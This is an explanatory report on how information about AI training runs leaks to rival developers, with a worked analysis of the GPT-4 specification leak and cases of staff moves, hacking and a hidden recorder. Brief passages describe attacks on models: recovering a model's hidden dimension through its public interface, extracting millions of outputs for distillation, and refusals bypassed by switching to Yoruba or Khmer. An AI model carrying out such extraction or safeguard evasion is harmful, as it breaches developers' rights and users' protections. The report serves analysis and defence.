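# Leaks of AI training-run information to rival developers, and the rules meant to prevent them

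## What a training run is and what information it produces

An AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 starts as a very large set of random numbers. A training run is the computation that turns them into a working model. Over days, weeks or months, thousands of chips run data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the numbers to reduce it. The final numbers, called weights, make up the model. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

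Training-run information is everything people know about how a developer trained a model, apart from the weights themselves. It includes the specification of the run, which covers the planned data, compute, settings and architecture (for example, the number of layers, or whether data pass through the same layers several times, a design called recurrent depth). It also includes the run log, which staff and machines keep during the run, and algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that produce a better model with the same compute). Much of this may legally qualify as a trade secret, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A leak happens when such information reaches outsiders without the owner's permission, whether by accident, disclosure or theft. Discussion of AI security has centred on theft of the weights, and it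 remains unclear how well rules designed to prevent that theft also protect training-run information.

Suppose a firm trains a small model to translate Italian recipes into English. The weights are a file of perhaps a hundred million numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. An output is a single English recipe. The product is the phone app that cooks pay for. The training-run information is what the staff know about the training, including that they used 40,000 pairs of recipes, that twelve layers worked as well as twenty-four, and that the first attempt failed because the same tiramisu recipe appeared nine hundred times in the data. A competitor can get outputs by buying the app. Learning why the first attempt failed wouldn't give the competitor the model, but it would help them avoid the same mistake.

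### The stages of a run and their records

In June 2026, Microsoft's model-building division, Microsoft AI, published *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report of more than a hundred pages that describes one such run in unusual detail. Most of the stages look similar at other developers.

Experiments on smaller models come first. Microsoft AI used a "ladder" of eight model sizes, from 365 million active parameters to about 35 billion. (A parameter is a single weight. In this design, a mixture of experts, only some of the weights work on any given piece of text, and those are the active ones.) From the results for its existing design the team fitted a curve,

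L = A·C^(−α) + E

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, C is the cost of training, and E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. A and α set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. The team then trained a candidate with some new idea at cost C′, noted its loss L′, and asked what the old design would have had to spend to do equally well. That sum divided by C′ is the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30 percent more compute, so the figure is a direct measure of what an algorithmic secret is worth. The fourth generation of Microsoft's design reached 1.69 against the second.

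Failed experiments also produce records, and they can use a lot of compute. For an earlier generation, the team trained two models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). One data mix leaned towards science and mathematics, the other towards code. Small tests had favoured the science mix on science questions, and it led early in the large run, but the code mix overtook it around halfway. The team hypothesises that two sources full of near-duplicate text, which made up 11.8 percent of the science mix and 0.3 percent of the other, help a small model but stop being useful in a large one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so the two runs together used about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to nine-tenths of what the main run of MAI-Thinking-1 later took.

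Data preparation happens at the same time. Microsoft AI crawled the web, extracted text from pages and PDFs, removed duplicates and spam, tried to remove AI-written text, and sorted the rest by topic and quality. The records of this work include the list of sources, the filter settings and the final mix, including 54.6 percent code and 5.4 percent mathematics. The mathematics was repeated more than five times on average during training, while some of the ordinary web text was never used. Outsiders hold some of this information, because the companies that sold datasets to Microsoft under confidentiality terms each know at least what they sold.

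Pretraining is the long central computation, in which the model learns to predict the next token. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips, then on another 3.55 trillion in a shorter phase with longer documents and more science. The run log for this stage records the loss curve, including several early spikes that staff traced to coding data and to a few of the model's experts being overloaded. It also records crashes, failing network links and restarts. Overhead of all kinds took 51 hours. Microsoft AI says 90 percent of the elapsed time was useful, so the main run must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks.

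The system periodically saves a checkpoint so that the run can restart after a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them), the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, so a thief who takes one gets some training-run information along with the model. Conversely, someone with the complete recipe, the data and 8,192 of the right chips could recreate Microsoft AI's weights without stealing them, because the company built its system so that two pretraining runs with the same hardware, software and configuration produce models identical to the last bit.

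Microsoft ran this stage in its own data centre, which limits the number of outsiders involved. It still used Datadog, an outside monitoring company, for near-real-time metrics and log search, and it referred persistent hardware faults to vendors or data-centre maintenance for repair. A developer that rents its chips also involves a cloud provider.

In reinforcement learning the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. At this stage a model learns to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes its answer. For each problem that Microsoft AI kept, the model made 128 attempts. The records are the problems (more than five million in science, mathematics and related subjects), the scoring rules, and the stored attempts. Outside vendors supplied some of the problems, and annotators at several of those vendors judged which answers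 people prefer. Some early runs collapsed, and returning to an older checkpoint often did not help because the weights had been damaged long before anyone could see it. The team instead trained a fresh copy of the model on reasoning stored from the collapsed run, and about a million examples brought it up to the old level. A rival with the same stored attempts could presumably do something similar.

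Testing goes on alongside all of this work. Its records are scores, private test sets and lists of weaknesses, such as requests that the model refused in English but answered in Yoruba or Khmer. Microsoft AI commissioned some test questions from vendors. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied raters who compared the model's answers with those of two Anthropic models on 1,276 tasks. Other outside recruits attacked versions still in development. People in these jobs see what an unreleased model can do but don't need to see its settings.

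### Five ways to learn about a rival's model

Developers learn a good deal about each other from information that its owners chose to publish. For example, Microsoft took the layout of its attention layers from Google's published Gemma 3, its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) from OpenAI, and the starting point for its reinforcement learning from a 2024 paper by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

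Disclosures required by law can contain little detail. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company ticked the box for "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text and named its own crawler and the public web archive Common Crawl, but did not name its private data suppliers. A careful competitor can still learn that some of the data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, and that three of OpenAI's earlier models generated part of the synthetic data.

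Outsiders also estimate details of training runs from public information, with mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a graph of loss against compute, with the compute axis rescaled so that GPT-4 sat at 1, which hid the real figure. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used that graph to estimate that GPT-4 had roughly 17 trillion parameters, assuming that loss on code and loss on ordinary language are comparable. Specifications that leaked later that year, which OpenAI did not confirm, indicated about a tenth of that. Outsiders still make such estimates. In the discussion under *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model has about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips it plausibly runs on. Such guesses can be right,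 but outsiders can't tell which ones are without a confirmed figure.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, and it requires no knowledge of how the original was trained. A distilled model may answer much like the original even if its architecture and data have nothing in common with the original's. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft's earlier Phi models distilled OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. For its new model, Microsoft AI states in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), "We don't distill from other labs."

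The remaining way is a leak, the subject of this report. The other four matter mainly as competing explanations. When a rival's new model resembles a secret one, a leak could explain the resemblance, but a paper that both teams read, a good guess, or a large collection of outputs may explain it equally well. It is usually easy to show that a rival could have learned something from a leak, but showing that it did takes evidence against each of the alternatives.

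### From publication to secrecy

Little of this information needed protection in 2020, because developers published it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, lists the number of parameters and layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight models, and reports that all were trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had 175 billion parameters, so any reader could calculate that training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of what MAI-Thinking-1 used.

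Three years later OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, data construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it would give further technical details to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. For later models, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, finds scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages in place of a paper.

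Other companies moved the same way, though the size of the shift is hard to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which introduced new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Rankings among the six companies scored in all three editions allow a somewhat better comparison. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while Anthropic and AI21 rose to the top. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late in releasing the one for Gemini 2.5. Training data and training compute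 are among the subjects about which the whole industry discloses least.

Microsoft's report is a partial exception. Microsoft AI published the architecture, the learning rates, the loss curve and an account of the data mix that failed. It declined to list its datasets or their suppliers, citing "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". The company concedes that the model "does not lead the field", which may partly explain the openness, since a developer that trails has less to lose by publishing.

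OpenAI's practice with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is closer to the norm. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of a few general sentences about diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, and doesn't give the model's size, architecture or training compute. OpenAI did disclose the scale of its hardware. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company described the run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive that gives a similar number and mentions a plan for 400,000 that were more or less ready to follow. Publishing a chip count lets a company advertise its strength while revealing little, because nobody can calculate training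 compute from it without knowing the length of the run and the efficiency of the chips.

OpenAI also says in the card that it tightened internal security around Astra, with encryption and stricter access controls for the checkpoints. Those measures protect the weights, but the results of failed experiments and most of a run log are stored elsewhere or remembered by staff.

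## Sorting the information by what it would save a rival

A large training run produces more records than a company can guard equally well. The company can decide which matter most by estimating how much money and time each would save a competitor.

Anthropic already makes judgements of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI models and their developers, let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

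A rough formula for the saving is

saving = (F − U) × (1 − q)

where F is what the rival would otherwise spend to find something out for itself, U is what it must still spend to check the leaked item and put it to use, and q is the chance that it would soon have learned the same thing anyway, from a paper, a guess or its own experiments. Nobody can fill in these figures precisely, but rough ones are usually enough to tell an item worth millions of dollars from one worth a few days' work. The ranking then takes five steps.

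1. Write the item as one sentence that a rival could act on. "The run log" won't do, because a log holds many items. "Near-duplicate web text stopped helping halfway through the large run" will.
2. Put it in one of five classes: that a model exists and when it is due; its scale; which method worked; what failed; working detail, such as code and settings.
3. Estimate F from the company's own accounts, since they show what it spent to learn the same thing.
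4. Estimate U and q for a particular rival. A company with 100,000 chips and a company with 2,000 can do very different things with the same sentence.
5. Set a date by which the item will probably have lost most of its value, and rank it again then.

A document ranks as high as the most valuable sentence in it. Pieces of information, such as the number of chips and the length of the training run, can also be worth more together than separately.

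### What each class is worth, and for how long

News that a model exists, and when it is due, saves a rival hardly any research and mostly affects the rival's schedule. A company that knows a competitor will launch in March can bring its own launch forward, or hold back a model that would look weak beside the new one. Early warning matters more when leads are short. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, for about a year. But the news site The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks, so two months' warning can be longer than a new model's time in the lead.

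The news is worth nothing to a rival after the launch, and sometimes the owner publishes it earlier. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to contribute to a debate about slowing AI development. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the newest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, compared with 179.4 for the company's strongest released model.

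Scale covers the number of parameters and tokens, the chips and the compute. A rival can use this information to set a budget, and to judge whether a competitor is ahead because it spent more or because it knows something the rival doesn't. The figures go out of date within a generation or two of models. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that by December 2024 the leading models were about a tenth of GPT-4's size. A company still building to GPT-4's parameter count would therefore have been copying a design that its competitors had dropped. Compute figures can also mislead if they cover only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

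Knowing which method worked usually saves a rival the most, because the rival can skip the search for it. The saving depends on the resources the search required, which vary enormously. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Many needed very little, so a rival with a few chips and a good researcher could have found them alone. Among those that needed a lot, the requirement doubled every year, which suggests that the newest compute-intensive methods are the most worth stealing.

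Methods for preparing data may deserve a higher rank than methods for designing models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of what a leading model takes, and secret recipes may differ from public ones. Still, a company that protects its architecture may have even more reason to protect its data filter settings.

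A working method keeps its value until competitors reproduce it, which can take only months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months. Part of the reason may be what the essay calls a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success shows others that something is possible and they then put effort into it.

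Records of failure save a rival from repeating the same experiments. For example, a competitor who had read how Microsoft AI's two data mixes compared could have skipped two large runs. Companies seldom publish their failures, so q is low, and this information probably stays useful longer than a successful method does. But many failures hold only at the scale tested. A rival who had obtained only Microsoft's early, small-scale results would have rejected the better mix.

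Working detail means code, settings, and the many small fixes that keep a run going. It saves engineers' time more than it saves experiments. For example, when a chip fails, the simple remedy is to reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculate that on a cluster of 100,000 chips this can waste up to 229 chip-days per failure, while copying the current weights from another chip's memory wastes about four. They write that most leading laboratories had already built the faster system but many smaller firms had not. Working code for it would help one of those firms a good deal but would be no use to a leading laboratory. Such detail tends to become useless once the hardware and software it was written for are replaced.

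A rival with plenty of chips and experienced staff would usually save the most by learning which methods work, followed by what failed, and then the working details, scale and timing. The working details may matter most to a rival that has chips but little experience.

### The GPT-4 leak, worked through

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's specification in March 2023, but on 10 July the research firm SemiAnalysis published an account of it, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources", and put the details behind a paywall. By the next day the details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, arranged as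 a mixture of 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. It was reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of around $63 million. OpenAI did not confirm any of these details.

Most of this is scale, and it allows an estimate of the training compute. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token (about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it) gives

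C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The figure for N in wide circulation is 280 billion. Two experts account for 222 billion of that, and the rest would be parts of the model that every token passes through. The published totals fit this loosely. Sixteen experts make 1.776 trillion parameters, and since "1.8 trillion" could be anything from 1.75 to 1.85, the shared parts could have up to about 74 billion. With N at 280 billion,

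C = 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware gives a second estimate. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform at most 312 × 10^12 operations per second, and in practice a training run achieves some fraction of that, called utilisation. The circulating figures are 25,000 chips, 34 percent utilisation and 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds,

C = 25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

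The agreement shows that the figures are consistent and that someone with such a cluster could have trained such a model in that time. Some rumours would fail this test. If GPT-4 had been a dense model, which uses all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, the run would have needed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice what the cluster could do in 95 days at full speed.

The match between the two sums does not show that the figures are true, because utilisation is hard to observe from outside and anyone who starts from the parameters and tokens can choose the value that makes the sums match. Later versions of the figures suggest how much that value can vary. *A Really Big Computer*, by the programmer George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023), gave the same number of chips but a higher total. Patel and Nishball, writing for SemiAnalysis a year after the leak, gave nearly the same total but a fifth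 fewer chips.

| Source | A100 chips | Days | Total FLOP | Utilisation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulating figures, July 2023 | 25,000 | 95 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 34% |
| geohot, August 2023 | 25,000 | 90 | 3 × 10^25 | 49% |
| Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 20,000 | 95 (midpoint) | 2.15 × 10^25 | 42% |

All three utilisations are conceivable, and the hardware calculation doesn't show which is correct. The first calculation doesn't determine the design either, because half the parameters and twice the tokens would give the same product.

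Repetition by several people is also weak evidence here. In June 2023 Hotz described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, and Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same", adding that such information gets passed around. Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, almost exactly the total in the SemiAnalysis account, which has twice as many experts. Perhaps both versions come from one source and somebody got the layout wrong. The news site Semafor had earlier reported a total of one trillion, which The Decoder noted no other source had confirmed.

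A competitor in 2023 could have used the leak to set a budget. It may have been more useful to learn that a mixture of experts worked at the largest scale anyone had then tried, if the account was right. The idea was nearly 30 years old, and Google had already published a language model that used it. Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because it was "replicable", and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match it soon. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the Epoch index about seven months after the leak, but this is not evidence that Anthropic used it. The budget figure has since lost its value. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

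### Why the answer costs less than the search

Most of the computing that goes into a model happens outside the run that produces it. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final training runs with other R&D compute spending at three companies. They used their earlier estimate for OpenAI and, for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, documents the companies filed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

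| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The filings give total spending but not the cost of individual runs. Denain and Wu estimated that cost by dividing each released model's estimated FLOP by the speed of the chips and their likely utilisation, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They counted models that came out up to three months after each spending period, because companies pay for the computing before the release. The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40 percent of it comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could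 have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

These shares imply that a rival who knew everything OpenAI had learned could have made the same models while saving at most nine-tenths of the money. The true saving must be smaller, because that nine-tenths also paid for synthetic data, which a rival would have to generate for itself, for basic research, and for models that OpenAI never released. A rival would also want to run some experiments of its own. The shares are measured in dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between the two is probably narrower when measured in operations performed.

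If followers save on experiments, they should spend a larger share on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Distillation could also explain MiniMax's higher share, since Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for that purpose. The figures show that exploration is expensive, but not how much of it a leak would make unnecessary.

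### A hypothetical with numbers

The imaginary firm that trains a model to translate Italian recipes has a rival, and both could list the same twenty ideas for improving such a model. Testing an idea costs $2,000, three of the twenty work, and the final run costs $30,000. Without a leak, the rival would spend $40,000 on tests and $30,000 on the run, or $70,000 in total. The table shows what it would spend after each of five different leaks, if it checks any leaked information about working ideas and trusts the rest.

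| What leaks | Tests still to pay for | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch date | 20 | $70,000 | $0 |
| The size of the model, which settles two of the ideas | 18 | $66,000 | $4,000 |
| The three ideas that worked | 3 | $36,000 | $34,000 |
| Ten of the ideas that failed | 10 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| The code, which cuts each test to $1,500 | 20 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

A full list of the seventeen failures would be worth as much to a rival as the three successes only if the rival had the same twenty ideas in mind, because then just three would remain to test. A rival that had never thought of the three good ideas could learn every detail of the failures and still not know what to do.

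None of the leaks shortens the final run or lowers its $30,000 cost, so a rival with $25,000 can't train the model, whatever it knows.

### What reduces the value of a leak

False information is the easiest limit to quantify. In the example, the rival could save another $6,000 by skipping the checks on the three ideas, but it would lose $30,000 if one of them were false and ruined the run. Skipping the checks therefore saves money on average only if the chance of such a failure is below $6,000 ÷ $30,000, or 20 percent. A rumour like the ones about GPT-4, which differed on the number of experts and the total size, would be too unreliable to use unchecked. With the example's numbers, a rival that has to repeat the checks still keeps most of the saving, but it would keep much less if each check needed a large run.

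A rival with too little compute may gain little from a stolen method, because some methods greatly improve efficiency only in large runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a mixture of experts might save 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A small company that stole the method could test it correctly in small runs and still conclude that it was hardly worth having.

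Knowledge also does not replace chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI's essay on catching up expresses doubt that copied methods could make up for a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a competitor's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to do its own training run, and the competitor would make further progress in that time. Large companies also copy from small ones, so copying does not consistently favour whoever is behind. These arguments apply to rivals that are short of chips and offer little reassurance to a leading laboratory worried about another of the same size.

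Some of the skill involved in training is never written down. A log may record that an engineer restarted a run on the ninth day with a lower learning rate, but not what she saw that worried her. Such skill transfers poorly through a leaked document and much better through an employee who changes jobs. The advice on fault recovery shows a milder version of the problem. The principle was public in 2024, but many smaller firms still used the slow method because it was simpler.

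### What outsiders can work out anyway

A leak is worth less if outsiders could have found the same facts legally, which is why the formula includes q. Sometimes they can determine a fact exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the public interface to recover the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models, which is the length of the list of numbers a model passes from layer to layer. A model's last step turns that list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but if the list has 1,024 entries, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, so enough sets of scores reveal the dimension. It was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, two older models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. The result did not reveal the training data, the compute or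 the method.

Estimates of compute are far less exact. Epoch AI combined satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona with another group's estimate to calculate that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. For Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and labelled the figure low-precision. That method assumes that models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute, so it will overestimate the compute used by any developer with unusually efficient methods.

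Anthropic has said that outsiders overestimated the compute used to train its models. In March 2025 the blog of the programmer Willison (2025) carried a correction from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In December 2026 Kaplan's article stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said such overestimates were typical, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's statement leaves open whether the largest models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

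One outside estimator then revised his figures. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted Anthropic's statement, and a commenter named Vladimir Nesov replied that he had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had inferred their size partly from Anthropic's prices, assuming that the chips serving customers ran at 60 to 70 percent efficiency. If the true figure is nearer 40 percent, the same prices imply a smaller model. He now guessed 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120.

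The arithmetic explains why modest errors produced a large one. If a developer uses r tokens for each active parameter, then D = r × N and

C = 6 × r × N^2

so any mistake about the size counts twice. Nesov's old assumptions give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and his new ones 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. The new ones are guesses too, which he adjusted to fit the one fact that Anthropic had released.

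Confirmed figures therefore keep some value even when estimates are easy to find. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively. For example, a rival that had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP because it believed Anthropic had needed that much now knows that a smaller run can be enough, but not how to achieve the same result with it. The loss figures that Anthropic published alongside don't show how either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have the same pretraining loss, 0.279, while their scores on the company's capability index rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a rival with the exact loss curve would still have to find out what Anthropic changed.

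## Finding the routes by which it leaves a company

The engineers who turned Claude 3.5 Sonnet into 3.7 know what they changed, and Anthropic presumably has records of it. A rival that can't work out what changed would have to learn it from those people or records. Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, share it with journalists and outside researchers, and occasionally spy. Suppliers of data and tests and the cloud companies that rent out the chips also hold some of this information. AI developers also leave files publicly accessible by mistake, and they now give AI agents access to internal systems.

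Who receives the information matters as much as what gets out. A public leak reaches every rival at once, but the owner can also see what it has lost. A theft may benefit only one rival, and the owner may never find out about it.

### Staff who change employer

Most knowledge that moves between developers probably moves legally, in people's heads. At the firm that translates Italian recipes, nobody could memorise the 40,000 pairs of recipes, but any engineer would remember that twelve layers worked as well as twenty-four. California, where most large American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor. A departing engineer must still keep trade secrets, but her old employer can't hear what she says in meetings at her new job.

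Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Several of them, including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had co-written the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had published GPT-3's specification, so most of what the founders could add was experience, such as knowing which experiments had failed. A similar group leaving today would know far more unpublished information.

A more recent case shows how hard it is to trace the effect. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired at least ten researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on GPT-4 and o1 and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was much better than Llama 4. The recruits presumably deserve some of the credit, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips and data. Even the recruits might struggle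 to tell which of their decisions came from general skill and which from confidential information.

The evidence is better when someone copies files, because copying usually leaves a trace. In 2025, xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that the engineer had copied files.

### Talk with the press and outside researchers

The GPT-4 specification is still the best-known leak to the press. Patel and Wong assembled it from many sources, none of whom needed to know much. One person might know the number of chips and another how long they ran, and each may believe they revealed nothing important. Any rival could read the account, but nobody has publicly shown that one acted on it.

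Journalists also hear about disappointing training results. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to some of the company's staff. Companies rarely publish this kind of failure, and a rival planning a similar run might have wanted to reconsider. But the same month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. A competitor that changed its plans that winter could have been responding to either report or to its own results.

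### Spying

A hacker can steal technical knowledge without reaching a company's models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not make the breach public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. Executives saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and the company did not tell the FBI. There is no public evidence that a rival received the details.

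The clearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes his March 2024 indictment on four counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the department, Ding moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. The files mostly contained working details of the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026, but the conviction does not show that any company used the files to build a competing system.

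### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for listening devices found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. OpenAI called the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had joined OpenAI in 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. The company dismissed him.

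The charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison, as Forlini reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026).

The FBI says that between 24 and 30 September Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building a recorder and encrypting its recordings. He also allegedly asked an office tool about meeting rooms, their calendars, and where the company's leaders met. The conference room had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that cameras elsewhere showed him near the room about six times in September, although he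 had no authority to use it.

OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. The FBI says it filmed him on 5 October going in and looking behind the television, where the recorder no longer was. He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI says that between the discovery and the arrest it suspended his network access, restricted where he could go and placed him on leave. If the FBI's account is right, those measures did not keep him out of the room where the first recorder had been.

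According to the FBI, executives used the room to discuss "proprietary research, product plans, and business-development opportunities", as well as the company's technical progress. These discussions could include launch dates or failed experiments. A recording may be more useful than a document, because people in a meeting say which results they think are important and which they doubt.

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or taking "model weights, source code, or customer data". A microphone in a conference room would not collect any of these, so the statement did not rule out that he had obtained what the recorder was meant to capture. By then, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked.

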